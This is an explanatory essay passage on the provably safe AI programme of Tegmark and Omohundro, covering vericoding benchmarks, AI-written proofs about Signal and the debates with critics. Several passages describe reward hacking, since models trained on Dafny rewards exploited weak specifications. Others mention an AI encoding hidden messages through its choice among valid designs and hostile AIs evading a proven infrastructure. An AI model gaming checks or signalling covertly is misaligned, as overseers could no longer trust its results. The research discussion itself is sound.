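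The 2025 paper was mainly about vericoding, Tegmark's term for having AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a human-written specification. One of the tasks is again binary addition, but this time the model starts from a specification. The specification defines which number a list of bits represents, and requires the output's number to equal the sum of the two inputs' numbers. The model has to write a program that handles the carrying, and prove that it meets the specification. Because the lists can have any length, testing could never cover every input, as a proof does.

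Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, coding exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. There are 7,141 in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs; 3,029 in Dafny; and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They removed faulty specifications and set aside a large group of Lean tasks with weak ones. They then tested nine models, giving them five attempts on most tasks. A solution counted if the proof checker accepted it and a script found no known form of cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to assume the result.

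| Task | Number of tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for existing Dafny code | 782 | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96% |
| Code and proof in Dafny | 2,334 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Code and proof in Rust | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Code and proof in Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The figures in the last column come from Tegmark's talk. The models rarely had trouble writing the program but struggled with the proof. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low score in Lean mainly to training, in which the models had mostly seen Lean used for mathematics. Tasks involving arithmetic on long numbers, including the addition task, were hard in all three languages. With ten attempts per task, all the models together solved 48% of these tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust.

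Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful solutions. In about 9% the specification was too weak, and in another 15% a language model had translated it poorly from another language. So nearly a quarter of the sampled proofs were valid but did not prove what the original task called for.

A training run can make this problem much worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, describes an attempt to train open models by rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their work. The score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. Dafny had checked the work correctly, and the models had found what it would accept. Tegmark and Omohundro would expect a hostile AI to behave this way, but these models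 had no hostile intent. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the score from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Tan had more success in Lean without training the model, by splitting each proof into smaller goals and feeding the checker's messages back to the model. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, this raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. The gain suggests that the 2025 scores understate what the models could do with better tools, although a pilot result can't replace the figure for the full benchmark.

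### The export conjecture

Tegmark's hopes for vericoding depend partly on his conjecture that smarter networks can export a larger fraction of what they have learned. He supports the conjecture by comparing cats with people, but offers no measurements.

The vericoding scores support the conjecture less strongly than they appear to. They show that newer models more often write correct programs on request, typically programs of under 100 lines. But the conjecture is about the fraction of what a network has learned that can be put into code, and nobody has measured the total. A stronger model can put more into code, but it has also learned more that may have no compact code, such as how to translate a pun, so the fraction could grow or shrink.

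A side result from Hayes and colleagues is the nearest thing to a measurement. The average overlap between a head's attention and its best program was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 79% in one with 3 billion. They suspect that a head in a larger model does a narrower task, which is easier to describe. This slightly favors Tegmark's view, but it rests on three small models and one kind of component. The programs also came from outside the network, so the result isn't evidence that a network can explain itself. A direct test would be to have successive models export one skill as ordinary code and see whether each model's code comes closer to that model's own performance.

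### Verifying Signal

Tegmark chose the encrypted messenger Signal as a real product to verify. In the November 2025 talk, he said that his team was already verifying it and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. In April 2026, his Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, announced the project as Signal Shot. Bhargavan (2026) described it in *Software Verification in Lean* as a challenge to the community. According to the Lean FRO (2026), Signal is a partner, and the project aims to verify both the protocol (the rules for exchanging keys and messages) and the Rust code that implements it. Slides by Tegmark and his colleagues (2026) begin with abstract models of the protocol and of an attacker.

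Tan built a benchmark from a project to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and in May described AI's preliminary results on it as weak. Six months later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *AlphaProof Code*, which concerns libsignal, the library that contains Signal's own implementation of the protocol. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and that a conversation becomes private again once an intruder has lost access to the device (post-compromise security). The proofs are about the machine code that the processor runs, which would include any back door that a doctored compiler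 inserted. This removes the worry Omohundro took from Ken Thompson, at least for Signal's code.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of a four-week project in which DeepMind's researchers worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents then wrote the proofs, about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Lean checks them. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor's instructions behave. That is about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but far more than the 300 lines of Python that Tegmark has said are enough, a figure that applies only to the checker.

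The agents found no new flaws in Signal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that, to show the method could find flaws, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the result insecure in both cases. According to the same article, the proof doesn't cover group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. The proof also assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the agents analyzed a test program for one-to-one messaging built from libsignal, not the entire library. This is a remarkable result about Signal's core, but it isn't the verified app that Tegmark promised, and it came from a much larger organization than his.

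### Two forecasts, three years later

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected that AI would soon automate the search for proofs about software. The Signal result supports that forecast, and so does a project Anthropic described in October 2026 in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with a partner, Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found. For comparison, verifying the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years.

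The properties proved are narrower than the security of a whole library. For a RISC-V library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. The method also needs a great deal of computing power, and Chaudhuri told reporters that DeepMind was a long way from being able to apply it to all the world's software. The forecast was right about who would write the proofs, but people still choose and review the properties to be proved.

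Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that once powerful AI did the work, interpretability would advance quickly enough to turn trained networks into verified code. That expectation has fared poorly so far. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had been one of the best-known advocates of reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explained that they had turned from that ambition to more practical problems on which they could measure progress.

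AI may not have been powerful enough in 2025 for a fair test, but that explanation is harder to apply to Anthropic, whose models were writing the library proofs in the fall of 2026. In December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team was moving its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Automation has therefore helped interpretability, but it produces English descriptions, which nobody can run in place of the network or prove theorems about.

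Tegmark kept working on interpretability. In 2024, a few months after MIPS, he, Joshua Engels and others published *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which showed that networks need more than one direction in their activity to represent some concepts. For instance, language models place the days of the week around a circle. When the researchers changed the activity on that circle, they could change the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use the circle to calculate. In January 2025 Tegmark co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long survey of what the field cannot yet do, with Nanda, Lindsey and others.

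In September 2026, Tegmark called conversion into verified code the ultimate challenge for interpretability. Nanda's team had already set full reverse-engineering aside, and Lindsey's was about to. The weekday circle illustrates how far researchers were from Tegmark's goal. It is one of the clearest cases of a language model calculating with a shape that researchers can draw, and one line of Python could answer the same calendar question. But researchers would still have to get from the circle to that line and prove that the line captures everything the network does with weekdays, a step that MIPS managed only for very small networks.

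## How researchers responded

Tegmark's critics mostly accepted that AI would become good at proving things about software, but they doubted that anyone could prove the statements he and Omohundro cared about most, which concern viruses, drones and people. Much of the debate took place in 2024 and 2025 on LessWrong and its sister forums, where Omohundro answered many of the critics.

### Proofs and the physical world

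Nora Ammann, a supporter of Guaranteed Safe AI, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She named Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which the world may not match. He starts with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked with a verification tool called PropCheck. The tool could guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely, since a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure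 risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

DNA is much harder. Dickson writes that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A perfect simulator would also need to know the body's starting state. Google scientists needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map one millionth of a human brain.

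Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass $m$ and position $x$, and the spring has stiffness $k$, then

$$m\ddot x=-kx\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12 m\dot x^2+\tfrac12 kx^2\right)=\dot x\,(m\ddot x+kx)=0.$$

The energy $E$ in the brackets therefore never changes, so the weight can never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point. This holds for all future time and can be shown without any simulation. Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He stressed that he and Tegmark want to design machines that people can verify, rather than verify whatever machines already exist.

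This answer works well for locks and motors but poorly for viruses, because nobody knows a quantity like $E$ that limits what a new virus can do to a body. Another commenter pointed out that even for simpler matter, scientists rarely derive their working models from fundamental physics. They choose approximations that suit the case and check them against experiments.

A different defender accused Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than the real one, which was to prove narrower claims, such as that a synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. That requirement is easy to write down, because the proof only has to show that the machine never produces a sequence containing one from a list of forbidden sequences. But Tegmark and Omohundro asked for more in their 2023 paper. In their bioterrorism scenario, the design software refuses any design that is not "provably safe for humans", and an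 AGI has just invented the virus, so it may not be on any list. The narrower machine would be well worth having, but it wouldn't reliably stop that attack. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that the broader requirement amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson's last difficulty is that, even with a proof, the buyer of a DNA synthesizer has to know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no back door or manufacturing defect. Checking might mean taking the machine apart, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper sensors can protect a machine that left the factory as designed, but they can't show that it was built correctly. Omohundro acknowledged a similar problem with steel beams. An engineer's model of a beam can be sound until an adversary interferes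 with how the beam is made, so Omohundro wants formal models to include the weak points in their own assumptions.

He wrote this under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), an essay in which Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, the director of FAR Labs, list fourteen projects, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Omohundro would separate the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that nothing within a burglar's reach carries information about the correct key. In a test of the physical side of the plan, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the lock project would not succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has a verified design and at least three consistent physical copies by the end of 2026. Goldhaber wins if the lock exists and, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. Goldhaber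 later put his own chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

A lost bet would show that three years after the manifesto, when AI was writing millions of lines of proof about software, nobody had produced a comparable proof for a simple physical device. Such a lock could still be possible.

### What would the formula say?

While the two men were settling terms, other readers asked what counts as picking a lock, since somebody might build a device that opens it in a way no locksmith has thought of. One reader expected any definition to have gaps and preferred to let an arbiter decide.

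In response to Tegmark's TED talk on keeping AI under control, a forum commenter pointed out that one can write a specification for a chess program because chess consists entirely of rules. But a rule against killing humans has to refer to humans, and nobody knows how to write a formula that does. The program receives only numbers from cameras and other instruments, so the formula would have to determine which patterns in those numbers are people, in every situation that might arise, including those set up by a clever adversary.

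Another commenter used an example from ordinary software to show that the difficulty arises even before any philosophical questions do. A programmer can prove that a program resists a large class of attacks, because that is a fact about the program. It is harder to prove that the program will never harm anyone else's computer. Some database server on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of normal requests triggers. To prove that the program never sends that sequence, the programmer would need a description of every server the program might contact, and a definition of harm for each.

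Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to begin with problems that people can specify. Besides secure logins, they want proofs that thieves can't empty a blockchain, and that encrypted messages stay secret even when a user resets a password or moves to a new phone. This is sensible, and the software that AI verified in 2026 supports this approach. But progress on these problems is weak evidence that anyone can specify the harder ones. A commenter with experience in cryptography recalled that his field took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. Tegmark and Omohundro also promise more than security. They say that people who want an AGI that never lies or invents bioweapons should impose those requirements, but each requirement needs a definition.

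A reader asked Omohundro whether he thought one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro described a more modest aim, which was to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks. The reader thought this could be a useful supplement to other safety work, but said that a hostile AGI might build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were potentially a huge problem. The future he has in mind requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous.

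This concession matters more than the dispute about DNA. A proof about a chip protects people only from software running on that chip. Protecting them from AI in general requires the rule to cover nearly every powerful chip in the world, which a proof cannot ensure.

### Networks, tools and loops

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks researchers overstate how well proofs can address AI risk. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated rules, and estimates that a million developers use it.

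He considers the parameters of neural networks hopeless to reason about. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. It is tempting to simplify by treating the numbers in the computer as exact, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

$$(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}=0,\qquad (10^{16}-10^{16})+1=1.$$

Because computers round numbers, the order of additions can change the result, and a GPU may not add numbers in the same order each time. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network that actually runs.

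Engineers can allow for rounding by calculating with intervals that are sure to contain the true value, but the intervals tend to grow. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the simplest interval method gives a range of −1 to 1 for $x-x$, which is always 0, because it ignores the fact that both terms are the same $x$. Better methods keep track of such connections, but a large network has an enormous number of them.

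Tegmark's plan avoids all this, because he doesn't want to deploy the network. Omohundro made the same point in a comment on his essay with Goldhaber. He granted that trying to bound the behavior of complex networks might not be fruitful, and said the AI should instead write a program or control policy and prove that the program or policy meets the safety requirements. If the AI can't do that, he wrote, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

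That answers the point about parameters but makes Hatfield-Dodds's next one more important. He is happy to use explicit software where it matches machine learning, but he doesn't believe it will do so at the things machine learning does best. He expects that some tasks will still require a network, and that people will have to deal with the risks of those networks somehow. Another commenter thought that Omohundro's rule, applied to every potentially dangerous use, would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Tegmark has said that verified code need not perform worse than a network, but someone must first have the code, and so far researchers have extracted complete programs only from very small networks. A law that bound every company would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, but everyone would still have to do without the things only networks can do.

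Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI can remain a mere tool that writes verified software for people, because someone will turn it into an agent with a trivial loop that repeatedly asks it which action a robot should take next and sends the answer to the robot. Tegmark and Omohundro have a partial answer. A robot with provably compliant hardware would check each action no matter who or what proposed it, so the loop could not bypass the check. But somebody has to specify which actions are acceptable in a world full of people, and any robot without the hardware will obey the instructions it receives.

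### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear superintelligence at least as much as Tegmark does. The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, where they answer no. They approve of society taking justified risks, and they think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people who write it may be wrong about how the world works.

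Their example is the rowhammer attack. One might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But if the program changes the cells on either side rapidly enough, electromagnetic interference can flip the protected cell. The proof would hold for ideal transistors but not for the real ones in the computer.

Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for more proof. He would include the memory chip's materials and electromagnetic behavior in the formal model, work out every dangerous pattern of memory access, and translate software into equivalent versions that never produce one. This might well stop rowhammer. But engineers know to model the interference because somebody discovered it, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about effects that nobody has discovered yet and that a superintelligence might find first.

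The two camps differ less about what to do now. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI to stop, comparing it to a car heading for a cliff, where complaints about the seatbelts would miss the point. Tegmark would outlaw AGI until someone can prove safety bounds for it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no such proof is possible, a law requiring one would be a permanent ban.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 a larger group of seventeen, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a broader and more careful version of the idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. An environment model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit,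 that the AI meets the specification according to the environment model.

Imagine an AI that controls the gates of a dam. The environment model describes rainfall, the gates and the water level. The specification might say that the chance of an overflow in any year must be below one in 100,000. The verifier has to show that

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the environment model, $\pi$ is the AI's way of operating the gates and $\varepsilon$ is the limit, here 0.00001.

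In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark had asked for proof that physical law rules out the harm, a stronger standard than an argument good enough to persuade a judge. Dickson thought supporters of guaranteed safe AI were also seeking failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected that this was unfair to the 2024 paper, which allows specifications to contain probabilities and verifiers to vary in strength. Dickson's description fits Tegmark's talk much better than the framework.

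The new paper also makes a weaker claim than the old one, whose title called its approach the only path. Goldhaber, another author of the new paper, pointed Hatfield-Dodds to a passage saying that the framework "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. It mentions one alternative, extracting an interpretable policy from a black box by automated mechanistic interpretability. So eight months after the old paper, Tegmark put his name to one that treats his own favorite method as one possibility among others and leaves the question of which works better to be settled by experience.

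Hatfield-Dodds had turned down an offer to be a co-author. He supports the research as part of a varied portfolio, but he found the paper too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other approaches. In his view the framework moves the problem around without solving it, since somebody still has to show that the environment model matches the world. A line of arithmetic makes his point clearer. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the model leaves out something that matters, and suppose the proven limit $\varepsilon$ holds whenever it doesn't. Then

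$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the guarantee for the real world is slightly worse than 1%. Improving it much requires a better model, because a stronger proof barely changes the total. Engineers can estimate $\delta$ for a dam from long experience. This is much harder with a hostile AI because, as Omohundro wrote in 2013, it would look for situations that the model gets wrong. He has since distinguished between chance events that an adversary can't affect, for which ordinary probabilities are enough, and events that only look random because nobody has yet tried to influence them.

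Ammann limits the claim further in a reply to the critics, defending this one framework rather than formal methods in general and focusing on systems within a particular range of capabilities. Such systems may be able to model and exploit human psychology, so dealing with them directly may no longer be safe for people. A certificate is appealing because it lets people accept a plan or design from such a system without having to trust what it tells them.

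A commenter asked how the verifier would account for human psychology. Verifiers often work with a sound overapproximation, a description that allows everything the real system could do and possibly more, so that whatever is safe under the description is safe in reality. Nobody has an overapproximation of the human mind tight enough to be useful. The commenter suspected that the proposal would work only for tasks whose correct answer is provably unique, and asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. Uniqueness matters because an AI that can choose among correct answers can use its choice to send the reader a message. If 1,024 designs satisfy the specification equally well, the choice can convey ten bits.

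Another critic in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce useful approximations of this kind, and added that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee is a bound that depends on a model of the environment, which is a good reason to watch for signs that the model is failing. Supporters also answered complaints about the lack of demonstrations. They pointed out that the framework was less than a year old, and that several of them meant to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at writing proofs.

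### The turn to security

One skeptic who commented on Ammann's post thought enough of the plan was worth saving, above all the use of AI to improve poor software security. The supporters' work has since moved in that direction. By the end of 2025 the guaranteed safe AI newsletter had turned to AI security and was appearing under the title *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by an advocate of the field, concedes Dickson's main point that a proof can show that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

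Researchers also examined the narrower question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. A June 2026 report, summarized on the discussion site Society Speaks as *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), addressed this question. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published the following month, acknowledges that verification cannot eliminate all risks, but predicts that it will secure a large share of the vulnerable components and leave a misaligned model fewer ways to attack its developers.

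ARIA, a British government research agency, backed work on the 2024 framework through its Safeguarded AI programme, and in 2026 it put out a funding call for AI-assisted proofs in cybersecurity. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the call rests on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which summarizes Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about proof checkers. One of the funded projects, Keystone, is building verified software for running language models, so that, for example, one customer's queries cannot leak to another customer on the same GPU. The language model itself remains an unverified neural network, which nobody would have deployed under Tegmark's original plan.
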